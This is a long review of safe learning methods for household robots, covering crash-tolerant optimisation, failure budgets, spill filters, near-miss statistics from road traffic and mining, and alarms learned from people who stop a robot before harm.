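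A cautious robot may find no useful next move that it can certify as safe. In that case, an optional rule in S.S. Explorer multiplies beta by 0.99 and checks again, repeating this until a move passes or beta reaches a minimum, which was 1.45 in the experiments. Reaching that minimum from 2 would take about thirty reductions. If the model is right, a move whose upper bound lies exactly on the limit has a 2.3% chance of tilting the jar too far when beta is 2, and a 7.4% chance when beta is 1.45. The robot learns nothing new about the jars between checks, so it accepts a move that it had just rejected on the same evidence.

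The pantry tests all used this rule, so they cannot show what difference it made. A larger test can. Shinde and colleagues ran the continuous version of S.S. Explorer 425 times on the maps with craters, both with and without the rule. With beta fixed, the robot reached the goal in 299 runs, broke the safety limit in 29, and did neither in 97. When it could lower beta, it reached the goal in 376 runs, broke the limit in 42, and did neither in only 7. That is 77 more successes for 13 more violations, or about six for each. (They attribute the violations mainly to poorly chosen model settings, which a robot in a home could easily have too.)

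Whether six more successes are worth one more violation depends on what is in the container. The extra violation may be acceptable with a tin of beans, but not with a bottle of drain cleaner. The tilt limit is the same for both, and the algorithm has no information about what they contain.

Shinde and colleagues suggest that the robot could either lower beta itself, down to the minimum, or report the value to a user, who decides before it moves. Automatic reductions are convenient, and people who have to approve every small step may soon stop reading the requests. But the robot can calculate the full reduction needed before moving its hand, so it needs to ask only once. At a pantry shelf, it can usually hold still safely while it waits for an answer.

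The robot should also ask about jars rather than beta, since few people could say whether a beta of 1.45 is acceptable. It might tell the user that it can't reach the rice without a higher risk of tipping the blue jar. The user may know that the jar is empty, or may move it, and either would help more than a lower beta. The people who own the jars and could be hurt by their contents have more right to make this decision than the company that wrote the software. The company should still set a minimum beta that users can't override, because a child or a visitor in the kitchen has not agreed to the extra risk.

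According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's machinery regulation requires a third party to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is unclear whether software that stops a robot from tipping jars counts as such a component. If it does, the assessor should test the robot at the lowest beta it can reach, because a robot that passed at a beta of 2 might be running at 1.45 by the time it reaches the back of the shelf.

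## Allowing failures that cost little

A robot that lowers beta at the pantry shelf reaches the rice more often and tips over a few more jars. If the jars are plastic and full of dried pasta, that hardly matters, and the robot might learn faster with no tilt limit at all. In *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020) compare such cases to a child learning to ride a bike, who falls a number of times, usually without much harm, and learns from each fall what not to do. Their industrial example is a drilling machine that breaks a few bits while it learns to drill faster.

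A robot that is never allowed to fail can also miss the best settings. Marco, Baumann and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints*, tested this on a mathematical function of two settings. They divided its range into four squares. Two diagonally opposite squares were safe, and every trial in the other two failed. Each method had 100 runs of 100 trials. SafeOpt never failed, but it never left the square it started in. Their method failed in about 21% of trials and found better settings. GoSafe can reach a separate safe area without failing, but only if the robot has a backup controller that works in time.

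### Learning from a crash that leaves no data

When a crash leaves no measurement, engineers usually give the failed trial an invented bad score, but choosing that score takes detailed knowledge of the robot and the task. Marco and colleagues instead use a model that can combine measurements from successful trials with failed trials recorded only as crashes.

Suppose a robot is learning how fast it can close its fingers on a potato crisp. It records the peak force when the crisp survives, but when the crisp breaks, it records only the break. A Gaussian process uses both kinds of result to predict the peak force at each closing speed. It treats a survival as an ordinary measurement below the breaking limit, and a break as a force somewhere above the limit, with every value above it equally likely. The model also estimates the limit itself, which must be higher than any force that a crisp has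 survived.

The chance that a new speed will succeed is then:

chance of success = Φ((estimated limit − predicted force) ÷ uncertainty)

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the estimated limit is 5 newtons, the predicted force is 4 and the uncertainty is 1, the chance of success is Φ(1), or about 84%.

To choose the next trial, the algorithm multiplies this chance by the expected improvement if the trial succeeds. A speed with an expected improvement of 10 points and an 84% chance of success scores 8.4. A riskier speed with an expected improvement of 20 points and a 30% chance of success scores only 6, so the robot doesn't try it. If the riskier speed's expected improvement were 40 points, it would score 12, and the robot would try it despite a 70% chance of breaking the crisp. Because this rule doesn't limit the risk of any single trial, it suits crisps much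 better than wine glasses.

The model reduced failures compared with invented scores. On a test function with ten settings, 22% of its trials failed, compared with 47% to 50% for three common ways of penalising crashes. With six settings the difference was smaller, at 31% compared with about 36%.

### Ten crashes for a higher jump

Marco and colleagues then used the method on Solo, a light four-legged robot that had to jump as high as possible. Higher jumps need more current, but if the motors draw too much, the voltage drops, the control boards shut all the motors down, and the robot lands badly. The algorithm tuned four gains for the knees and hips. After each successful jump, it received the height and the sum of the eight motors' peak currents, but after a failed jump it received only the information that the jump had failed.

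Ten of the 50 jumps failed. The best settings came on the 26th jump, during a stretch that mixed high jumps with failures. When the researchers repeated that jump ten times, it averaged 78.4 centimetres. Other engineers had reached 65 centimetres on the same robot after a lot of tuning by hand. Marco and colleagues put the improvement at about 34%, which is right if both heights are measured from the robot's standing height of 25 centimetres.

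The best jump was close to the region where jumps failed, so an overcautious current limit might have ruled it out. But the experiment doesn't show that all ten crashes were necessary, because the researchers did not run a cautious method on Solo for comparison.

The crashes also made it possible to estimate the safety threshold, which a cautious learner normally needs in advance. The model estimated that Solo fails above a total of about 112 amperes, which was previously unknown. Marco and colleagues suggest storing this figure for later safety mechanisms. Anyone who does so should subtract a margin, because on the test functions, where the true limit was known, the estimates were on average slightly too high, and a limit that is too high lets a later robot fail.

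### Setting a budget of failures

The crash-tolerant method can fail any number of times, but in excursion search the user sets a maximum number of both failures and trials. The algorithm takes into account how many of each remain. It explores the safe regions it has found while it can still learn from them, and otherwise searches outside them and risks a failure. Excursion search doesn't need a safe seed.

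The name comes from the mathematics of random curves, where an excursion is a stretch in which a curve rises above a chosen level. A curve will probably cross a very high level at most once, and the crossing will be close to the curve's peak. The algorithm therefore estimates the best possible result and looks for settings where its model is likely to cross that level steeply. Early on, the estimate is far from any result so far, so the algorithm tries unfamiliar settings. Later, the estimate moves closer to the best results, and the algorithm refines those instead. Marco and colleagues report that it used its failure budget more efficiently than existing methods and generally ended up closer to the best setting.

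A failure budget lasts longer when the robot takes smaller risks. If the robot may break three crisps and each trial has a 20% risk of breaking one, it uses up the budget after 15 trials on average. At a 50% risk, it does so after six. A resident would probably find "up to three broken crisps" easier to judge than a value of delta. But the budget limits only the number of failures, so a broken crystal glass counts the same as a broken crisp.

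### When a person reports the crash

Sometimes no sensor can measure whether a trial went well, but a person watching can easily tell. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) presents CrashPBO, a method in which a person says which of two trials was better and can also report a trial as a crash. The algorithm adds comparisons that rank each crashed trial below every successful one. After eight successes, for example, a single crash adds eight comparisons, which steer the search away from settings similar to those that crashed.

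On mathematical test functions, crash reports cut the average crash rate by 63%, from 30% of trials to 11%, when each new trial was compared with the best one so far. When the algorithm proposed two new settings at a time, the rate fell by only a third, from 18% to 12%. In the same comparison, SafeOpt rarely crashed when its model settings were correct, but it did no better than random search. On standard test functions, where its model settings were guesses, it crashed slightly more often than CrashPBO. A robot that forbids failures based on guessed model settings can therefore still fail often and learn little.

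Menn and colleagues also had three members of their laboratory tune a small quadcopter's backflip. Each person watched 15 flips, two or three of which crashed, and settled on a different style: small, round or fast. A trial that crashed took a median of 75 seconds, including the reset, against 25 for one that didn't, so a crash added about as much time as two more flips. On GoSafe's pendulum, avoiding each fall took roughly ten extra trials, which would take more time than it saved if falls were as quick to recover from as these crashes.

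In a test of swinging a pendulum upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with CrashPBO, compared with 8 with the same algorithm without crash reports and 9 with random settings. With a small weight attached, the counts were 6, 8 and 12. Menn and colleagues report only one run of each, so luck may explain part of the difference.

People may report anything they strongly dislike as a crash. When one user drove a one-wheeled robot over a ramp, all three reported "crashes" were times the robot turned too slowly. These reports help tune a robot to a user's taste, but they are a poor source of safety limits because they don't separate dangerous settings from annoying ones.

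### Fewer failures, but not none

A robot can also learn to recognise approaching failure while it trains. Heim and colleagues tested an older method of this kind on a simulated hovering craft. They deliberately started it with a badly wrong estimate of which actions were safe, and it failed about 20 times in 250 trials before the estimate was nearly right. Their simulated runner failed at the same rate, in 8% of 500 trials.

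Their proof helps explain why some failures remain. They prove that the estimate becomes correct if the learner keeps trying random actions forever and starts by assuming that too many actions are safe, but that assumption leads to failures. Their practical algorithm chooses actions using a more cautious estimate, which prevents many failures but means the proof no longer applies.

In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues use recorded failures to train a neural network that estimates the chance of a violation in the near future. When the robot's main controller proposes an action for which this chance is too high, a second controller takes over and steers towards safety. Both controllers and the network continue to learn during the task.

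The researchers tried Recovery RL on a surgical robot that had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. They collected the recordings by repeatedly steering the tip towards the nearest obstacle, and 649 of the 6,000 recorded steps contained violations. In training, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method, and between 2 and 20 times as many in six simulated tasks. These ratios are a poor measure of how many violations remained. A robot with 30 successes and 10 violations has three times the ratio of one with 10 successes and 10 violations, but has done just as much damage.

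The remaining violations had different causes in different tasks. In a simulated task of lifting a block without toppling others, the second controller was already active in more than 95% of violations, so the network had detected the danger but the controller couldn't prevent the violation. On the surgical robot, the second controller was never active when a violation happened, because the network, which worked from camera images, hadn't detected the danger.

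A later approach moves the early mistakes into a simulator. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) first train a controller only to avoid failure. A second controller then explores, and the first takes over when the worst outcomes it predicts become too bad. They compare this to hikers, who can explore unfamiliar ground because they know how to avoid falling almost anywhere. The method greatly reduced mistakes but didn't eliminate them. Both stages ran in simulation, with a cart balancing a pole and with a drone, so the results don't show how well such a safety controller would work on a real machine.

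### Spilling Skittles instead of soup

If the robot needs real failures, people can replace the dangerous object with a harmless one. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) taught a robot arm about spilling with an open bag of Skittles. They made 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without spilling, and 150 of lifting it and spilling sweets on the table. They then marked by hand the images that showed spilled sweets.

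From the recordings, a neural network called a world model learned to predict how a movement would change the scene. It works with a compressed description of the camera images, known as a latent representation. A second network learned to recognise spills in that description and gives each scene a margin, which is negative if something has spilled. The system, a Latent Safety Filter, then learns a value V for each scene:

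V(now) = the smaller of the margin now and the best V that any next action can reach

Suppose the bag has just jerked upwards. Nothing has spilled, so the margin is still positive, say 5. But if every action leads to a scene with a V of −1, the current scene's V is already −1 and a spill is unavoidable. The filter checks the predicted V before each action and overrides the robot's usual controller once V is only slightly above zero. The robot can practise these rescues in the world model without spilling any more sweets.

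To get a controller that spilled often for the main test, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end, with the opening secretly sealed. With an unsealed bag, this controller spilled in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it. The spills were also smaller with the filter. The controller alone often spilled about 85% of the bag, whereas three of the four spills with the filter were a single Skittle and the fourth was 24% of the bag. The filter didn't hinder a better controller, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

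The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. But it failed to prevent spills from classic and peanut M&M's bags, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. With the classic bag, it began to intervene before the spill, but too late to prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the system recognised the bags as similar but could not predict how the new ones would move.

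Soup differs from Skittles far more than M&M's do, partly because it keeps sloshing after the robot stops. The filter also intervenes only at the last moment, and as strongly as it can, which may keep sweets in a bag but could throw soup over the rim. Spilling even a spoonful of hot soup can scald a child, whereas losing one Skittle is trivial. The filter has no formal guarantee. It can prevent only the kinds of failure that its world model can predict, so somebody would have to record some soup spills as well.

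Cold soup would be a better stand-in because it moves more like hot soup and can't burn anyone, though many soups are thicker when cold and slosh less. The robot would also have to learn from another source that the real soup is hot, since hot and cold soup can look the same to a camera.

Simulated objects cost even less to break. *OOPSIEVERSE*, by Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, adds damage from force, heat and liquids to simulations of 32 household tasks. Each object starts with 100 health points and loses some when, for example, the force on it exceeds a set limit. The researchers removed every demonstration in which an object fell below 95 points and trained a controller on the rest. On a real arm that shelved a cereal box and poured water, this cut unsafe behaviour from 75% to 15% of 20 trials. It is still unclear whether simulated breakage matches real breakage. People set the damage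 limits by hand, and in the real trials the researchers judged by eye whether the robot had toppled something fragile or spilled water on a laptop.

### When is a failure cheap?

A failure is minor only if it is minor for whoever bears it. Solo's crashes damaged, at worst, the researchers' own robot, and the researchers had chosen to run the experiment. If a home robot breaks a cup, the resident loses the cup while the manufacturer gains the data. A cup that costs the manufacturer almost nothing may be the one the resident drinks from every morning, so the manufacturer can't decide alone how much the loss matters. Whether the resident has agreed to the experiment is a separate question.

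The failure must also be reversible. Menn and colleagues build this into their definition of a crash, which may require a reset but must leave the system recoverable. In a home, the system has to include the floor, the furniture and the people. Someone can sweep up spilled rice in a few minutes, but nobody can undo a scald. Small failures can also add up, so a failure budget would help. One glass of water spilled on a wooden floor does no lasting harm, but fifty in the same spot might.

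The hardest condition to meet is that the robot must be able to tell beforehand that a failure will do little damage. Most water spills are harmless unless they reach something like a laptop, and the robot has to decide whether to risk a spill before it knows where the water will go. It should therefore judge a trial by its worst plausible result, even if the usual result is a wet worktop. In the laboratory, equipment often limits that worst result. Solo's control boards cut the power, and the pendulum had a device to stop it from swinging too far. A household robot could limit the damage by practising over the sink with cold water and a plastic cup.

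A robot can't tell from a camera image that a cheap-looking glass is a family heirloom, so it should practise only with glasses that someone has said it may break.

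## What near misses reveal about accidents: road traffic and industry

Some harms have no mild version that a robot could safely learn from. It can't be allowed to run into a toddler to find out how close is too close, but it may come close many times without touching anyone. Road engineers and industrial safety managers have studied such near misses for decades, because serious accidents are too rare to learn from quickly. Their results suggest when near misses can replace accidents as data.

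### Measuring how close two cars came

Road researchers call a near miss a traffic conflict, meaning that two road users come so close that they risk colliding if neither changes speed or direction. A common measure is the time to collision:

time to collision = gap between the vehicles ÷ speed at which the gap is closing

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is 20 metres behind one travelling at 10. The gap closes at 5 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the car in front is also braking at 2 metres per second squared, the time to collision falls to 2.6 seconds. Researchers call this second figure the modified time to collision. For vehicles whose paths cross, they often use the post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it.

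Researchers can count near misses as conflicts below some limit, such as 3 seconds, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that this count does not measure how likely a crash is. Researchers used to convert the count into a crash likelihood with a fixed ratio, which assumes that the same share of near misses ends in a crash everywhere.

Extreme value theory does without the fixed ratio. It is a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate how often a river will rise higher than it ever has on record. For roads, researchers keep only the closest calls, fit a curve to how quickly they become rarer as they get closer, and extend the curve to zero seconds, which is a collision. One common curve is:

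share of close calls that pass the limit by at least y = (1 + ξ × y ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets how quickly the share falls, and ξ sets the shape of the curve's tail. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential and the formula becomes exp(−y ÷ σ). A positive ξ gives a thicker tail, so extreme events are more common. With a negative ξ, the tail ends at y = σ ÷ |ξ|, and anything beyond that point has zero probability under the model.

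Songchitruksa and Tarko, in *Using Imaging Technology to Evaluate Highway Safety*, were among the first to apply the theory to crashes. They filmed eight hours of traffic at each intersection and found a promising relationship between their estimates and the recorded crashes, but the estimates were very uncertain. In a simulation, a few weeks of observation gave about the same precision as three years of crash records.

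### Two hundred close passes and no contact

A household robot could use the same method on furniture. Suppose it has passed furniture 10,000 times, came within 10 centimetres on 200 of those passes, and never touched anything. On average, the 200 close passes went 2 centimetres beyond the 10-centimetre mark. If the tail is exponential, the expected number of contacts is:

200 × exp(−10 ÷ 2) ≈ 1.3

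The estimated rate is therefore about one contact in every 10,000 passes, although the robot hasn't had any yet. Estimating the rate from ten real contacts with the furniture would take about 74,000 passes.

If the average were 3 centimetres instead of 2, the expected number of contacts would be 200 × exp(−10 ÷ 3), or about 7, which is roughly five times as many. With 200 readings, the robot is unlikely to get the average wrong by a whole centimetre. It could also count the passes that came within 4 centimetres, which should number about 10 if the average is 2 and about 27 if the average is 3.

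The shape of the tail is harder to determine, because it depends mostly on the few closest passes.

| Average distance beyond the 10 cm mark | Shape of the tail | Expected contacts in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | Slightly thinner than exponential (ξ = −0.1) | 0.5 |
| 2 cm | Exponential | 1.3 |
| 2 cm | Slightly thicker than exponential (ξ = 0.1) | 2.4 |
| 3 cm | Exponential | 7.1 |

Even with 200 readings, the robot could easily mistake one of the slightly thinner or thicker tails for an exponential one, and its estimate could then be wrong by a factor of two or three. Such an estimate is accurate enough to decide whether the robot should slow down near chairs, but not to promise parents that the robot will almost never touch a cot.

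### Do the estimates match recorded crashes?

Hussain, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting*, tested the method at three intersections in Queensland, Australia. They filmed each one on four weekdays from 6 am to 6 pm. Software tracked the vehicles and calculated the modified time to collision for cars following one another. The researchers used the closest call in each traffic-light cycle to estimate how many rear-end crashes to expect in five years. They compared this estimate with recorded crashes for the same weekdays and hours in fair weather.

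| Intersection | Conflicts filmed | Crashes estimated for five years | Crashes recorded in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 2,984 | 4.7 | 6 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 3,829 | 10.4 | 16 |
| Logan–Kessel | 2,772 | 6.0 | 9 |

Hussain and colleagues call this a close match. All three estimates were too low, totaling 21 crashes against 31 recorded, but they ranked the intersections correctly. A fixed ratio of crashes to conflicts would not have done so, because Appleby–Stafford had more conflicts than Logan–Kessel but fewer crashes. With only three intersections, though, a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The estimates were also very uncertain, with 95% intervals running from zero to about 30 crashes at every intersection.

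A more recent study, *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026), simulated the morning rush hour at five intersections in Leeds, five times each. The simulated drivers came from a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. When the researchers fitted a separate tail to each simulated hour and averaged the results, all five predictions fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate. At the intersection with the most crashes, they predicted 4.25 a year, while police had recorded 2.67. But the intervals were wide, because each intersection had only one to eight crashes in three years.

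The predictions changed sharply when Liu and colleagues pooled the five hours and fitted a single tail to all of them. At one intersection, the prediction fell from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, although the simulated traffic was the same. At another, it fell from 0.24 to zero, although police had recorded two crashes there in three years. The fitted tail for that intersection began 1.5 seconds from a collision and ended about 0.2 seconds from one, so it gave a crash zero probability.

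Liu and colleagues also counted the simulated crashes directly. At the intersection with 2.67 recorded crashes a year, the simulated drivers crashed 27 times in five hours, a rate of more than 47,000 a year. The model had learned from many real close calls but hardly any real crashes. A home simulator could likewise produce realistic near misses but unrealistic accidents.

Researchers can test some predictions about rare, severe events without waiting for crashes. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) used sensor data from Waymo's self-driving cars to predict how many near misses of each severity should occur, then compared the predictions with the actual counts. The model predicted too many of the most severe near misses and too few of the milder ones. Similarly, a robot could use how often it passes 5 to 10 centimetres from furniture to predict how often it should pass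 within 2 centimetres, then check that prediction against the actual count.

*A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) found that the accuracy of simple extreme value models varied with the measure of closeness. For a robot, distance alone is probably a poor measure, because passing 5 centimetres from a table is much riskier at walking pace than at a crawl.

### Crashes that nobody tried to avoid

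Extending the curve to zero assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of close calls. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) describes this as assuming the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to unobserved levels. The assumption fails if crashes and close calls happen for different reasons.

The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study used video and other instruments to record everyday driving. It captured 69 crashes, including very minor ones, and 761 near-crashes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg point out in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that 54% of the crashes involved a single moving vehicle, for example one that hit an object or a parked car. Only 8% of the near-crashes were of this kind.

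Part of the reason may be how researchers define a near-crash. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, counts an event as a near-crash only if somebody involved makes a rapid evasive manoeuvre. If a driver falls asleep, drifts off an empty road and drifts back on, the event doesn't count, because nobody swerved or braked. Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* reports that drivers in the 100-Car study reacted to the danger in 95% of near-crashes but only 66% of crashes. In a study of truck drivers, recorded safety events (mostly sudden manoeuvres) were least frequent just before dawn, so relying on them would make that seem the safest time to drive, even though crashes caused by tiredness are most frequent then.

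A robot that records a near miss whenever it brakes hard would have the same gap in its data. It brakes for the chairs its sensors detect, but if they can't detect a glass door, the robot will record no near misses with the door before hitting it.

Knipling still accepts that a specific kind of near miss may work as a model for a specific kind of crash. For example, hard braking may work as a model for collisions with the vehicle in front. Hussain and colleagues followed this principle when they used rear-end conflicts to estimate only rear-end crashes.

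### Heinrich's triangle

In industry, the idea that small accidents predict large ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American safety engineer. In the 1930s, after analysing about 50,000 incidents, he proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Safety managers usually draw the ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

The triangle combines a claim about numbers with a claim about causes. Few people dispute that minor accidents outnumber major ones, but the exact ratio is doubtful. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, note that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can check the ratio. The claim about causes matters more. Heinrich wrote in 1941 that accidents without injury usually have the same main causes as major injuries. If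 so, a company could prevent deaths by eliminating small accidents. By its 1980 edition, Heinrich's book acknowledged that the circumstances of minor and major accidents might differ.

Yorio and Moore used records from 27,446 US mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether less serious incidents at a mine predicted a death there the following year. Each permanently disabling injury multiplied the odds of a death by 6.6, and each reportable incident without injury by 1.08. But large mines have more incidents of every kind. When the researchers controlled for hours worked and for the other types of incident, these figures fell to 1.37 and 1.02, and less serious injuries no longer had a detectable effect.

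The incidents without injury included serious events that mines had to report, such as roof falls, explosions and fires that burned for more than half an hour. If even these add only about 2% each to the odds of a death, a robot's harmless bumps into chair legs are unlikely to predict much about scalds. However, after allowing for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 working days to injuries in one year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year, compared with mines that lost none. Past incidents can therefore help identify a dangerous workplace, even if they don't predict how someone will die there.

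Assuming that minor and serious accidents share causes can also direct attention to the wrong hazards. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, a former safety director at General Motors recalls that the hazards behind deaths had nothing to do with those behind sprains and strains, and that senior managers were hard to convince of this because they believed in Heinrich's triangle. A robot manufacturer could make the same mistake if it halved the number of bumps and assumed it had also halved fires.

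In *Conditions of occurrence of major and minor accidents*, Hale calls the belief that studying minor accidents prevents major ones "only partly true". Knipling and af Wåhlberg quote Hale's advice to "assume that the causes are different until proven otherwise", which is a sensible default for robots too.

### When a near miss counts as a success

A learner that treats a near miss as a success learns nothing from it, even when the near miss has the same cause as real accidents. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which luck helped prevent failure. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but their ratings after a failure were significantly different.

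In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

A robot rewarded only for success would make a similar mistake. In *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars with a huge safety penalty for crashing and none otherwise. A near miss therefore scored as well for safety as a wide pass. The cars also lost points for time taken, so a quick near miss scored better overall than a slow, careful pass.

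This can work in a simulator, because the learner crashes often enough for the penalty to have an effect. In a home, the penalty may come far too late. Suppose a robot gains 1 point each time it squeezes past a vase instead of going around it, and loses 10,000 points if it breaks the vase, which happens once in 1,000 tight passes. On average, the robot loses 9 points per tight pass. But it has an 82% chance of making 200 tight passes without breaking anything. It would then have received 200 rewards and no penalties, so its training would favour tight passes even more.

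A graded safety function would prevent this, but it has to reflect how quickly a situation can turn dangerous. Cao and colleagues point out that a small change near an accident can require a completely different action. For example, a car may be able to turn left safely in front of an oncoming car, but have to stop if the oncoming car is travelling slightly faster.

Many robots never receive such graded information. According to *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of the data used to train robots, researchers often discard near-failures or label them only coarsely. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) divides its training data into successful runs to imitate and collisions to avoid, so a run that misses a table leg by a centimetre would presumably be imitated. The next section describes robots that do learn from near-contact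 labels or from people who stop them.

### Hazards without a near miss

Near misses can replace accidents as data only if the danger grows gradually, the robot can measure it, and the near misses have the same cause as the harm. Moving past furniture usually meets these conditions, as long as the robot's sensors can detect the furniture. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler also builds up gradually, but a robot with only cameras can't measure it. Adding a detector would solve that problem, but a mismatch in causes is harder to fix. If the robot nearly spills things only because it walks too fast, those near misses give it no information about what happens when a dog runs into its legs.

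With some household hazards, no near misses come before the accident. A robot could clean a toilet a hundred times with bleach and a hundred times with an acidic limescale remover without a near miss. If it used both products in the same bowl, they would react and release toxic chlorine gas. A gas sensor might detect the chlorine, but someone in the bathroom could already be breathing it.

Serving food to someone with a nut allergy is similar. A robot learns nothing from a hundred lunches without nuts about what happens when it adds some. It can't safely start with a small amount either, because even a trace can cause a severe reaction in some people.

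A person might still notice the robot reaching for the peanut butter and stop it in time. Safety managers would call that a near miss, and it could reveal that the robot confuses two jars. But the person would stop the robot only because they already knew about the allergy. The robot has to get such facts from people, product labels or written safety rules, because it can't learn them from its own close calls.

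## Learning from a person who stops the robot before harm

When a person stops a robot as it reaches for the peanut butter, they mark the situation as dangerous before anyone is harmed. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent et al., 2025) shows how a few dozen such stops can be used to build an alarm with a known miss rate.

A person watches the robot work, usually in a simulator, and stops it as soon as its behaviour looks unsafe. The robot then records its state at that moment, such as its position, tilt and velocity. The person doesn't explain why or rate how bad the situation was. From then on, an alarm sounds whenever the robot's state is too similar to a recorded one. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the similarity threshold.

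### From four stops to an alarm

Suppose a robot carries tea past a toddler every day. A parent has stopped it four times, when it was 50, 60, 64 and 90 centimetres from the child. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example describes the robot's state only by its distance from the child.

The robot first calculates how far each stop is from the nearest other stop, which gives 10, 4, 4 and 26 centimetres. It then uses the largest of these gaps as the reach of its alarm. The alarm sounds within 26 centimetres of any recorded stop, or anywhere from 24 to 116 centimetres from the child. (It would be silent at 20 centimetres, but a robot approaching from across the room would already have set it off.)

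Suppose the parent is about to stop the robot a fifth time. If all five stops come from the same kind of situation, each is equally likely to be the most isolated. The alarm can miss the fifth stop only if that stop is the most isolated, so the chance of a miss is at most one in five.

A user who accepts more misses can have a shorter reach. The robot sorts the gaps from smallest to largest and uses gap number k:

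k = (number of stops + 1) × (1 − allowed miss rate), rounded up

With four stops and an allowed miss rate of 40%, k is 3 and the reach is 10 centimetres. The alarm then covers 40 to 74 centimetres and 80 to 100 centimetres.

An alarm based only on stops may sound on many harmless trips. Feldman and colleagues reduce these false alarms by also using the trips the person did not interrupt. They subtract the distance to the nearest safe state from the distance to the nearest stop, so the alarm is less likely to sound in situations that resemble safe trips. The limit on misses holds for any measure of similarity, and a poor measure only causes more false alarms.

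### How many stops does the robot need?

If the alarm has the full reach, its chance of missing the next stop is at most 1 ÷ (number of stops + 1). This limit is 5% after 19 stops, 1% after 99, and one in 10,000 after 9,999. A family that stopped its robot once a week would reach 19 stops in under five months and 99 in about two years, but 9,999 would take about 190 years. The tail estimates used for road traffic can cover such rare events with less data, but only by assuming a shape for the tail.

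These limits are averages over all the sets of stops that the robot might have collected. A family has only one set, which may be unlucky. For a simple alarm that compares a single danger score with that of the mildest recorded stop, the chance that the true miss rate is above 5% after 19 stops is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. The family would need 59 stops to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%.

Demanding a lower miss rate than the data support makes the alarm nearly useless. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, prove this for alarms that only rank a new situation against recorded unsafe ones:

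share of safe situations with a false alarm ≥ 1 − (number of unsafe examples + 1) × allowed miss rate

To keep the miss rate to 1% with 19 examples, the alarm must sound in at least 80% of safe situations. Luo and colleagues recommend about 50% more examples than the minimum, or roughly 30 for a 5% miss rate. They tested the method on recorded driving data, where the alarm had to predict when another car would come too close. Most of the experiments used about 50 unsafe examples. The miss rate stayed within its limit, and in many tests fewer than 1% of safe situations caused a false alarm.

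The miss rate applies only to unsafe trips. If the robot needs stopping on one trip in 100 and the alarm misses 5% of those, one trip in 2,000 becomes unsafe without a warning. A less sensitive alarm can therefore be enough for a robot that is already careful.

The limit also applies to each event separately, so misses may still cluster. Luo and colleagues argue that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but may matter to a company with many vehicles. The same goes for household robots. If a popular new pushchair looks unlike anything in the recordings, every robot with the same alarm could miss it in the same week.

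### Stopping drones that were not really flying

Feldman and colleagues tested their alarm on quadcopters. In one task, a neural network had to steer a drone through a gate using camera images. One researcher watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed unlikely to make it through. The alarm learned from 30 of these stops and 100 safe flights, and the researchers tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 20 random splits of the data. On average, the alarm missed no more of the stopped flights than its limit allowed, whichever limit they chose. Compressing the images with simple methods fitted to the safe flights caused fewer false alarms than compressing them with a large general-purpose image model.

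In another task, a simulated drone had to cross a room with four obstacles that its controller did not account for. It hit an obstacle in 52% of flights. Here the software labelled unsafe flights automatically, marking each collision. With data from 25 collisions and an allowed miss rate of 20%, the alarm ended unsafe flights early enough that none of the 50 test flights crashed.

The labels for the gate flights came from the researcher stopping the drone when it looked likely to fail, whereas those for the obstacle flights came from actual failures. Both were harmless because they happened in a simulator, so the experiments do not show whether a person could stop a real drone in time.

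### When the robot starts to avoid its own alarm

The guarantee requires the recorded unsafe events and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This condition can hold if the robot only sounds an alarm, but it may fail if the robot changes course to avoid triggering the alarm.

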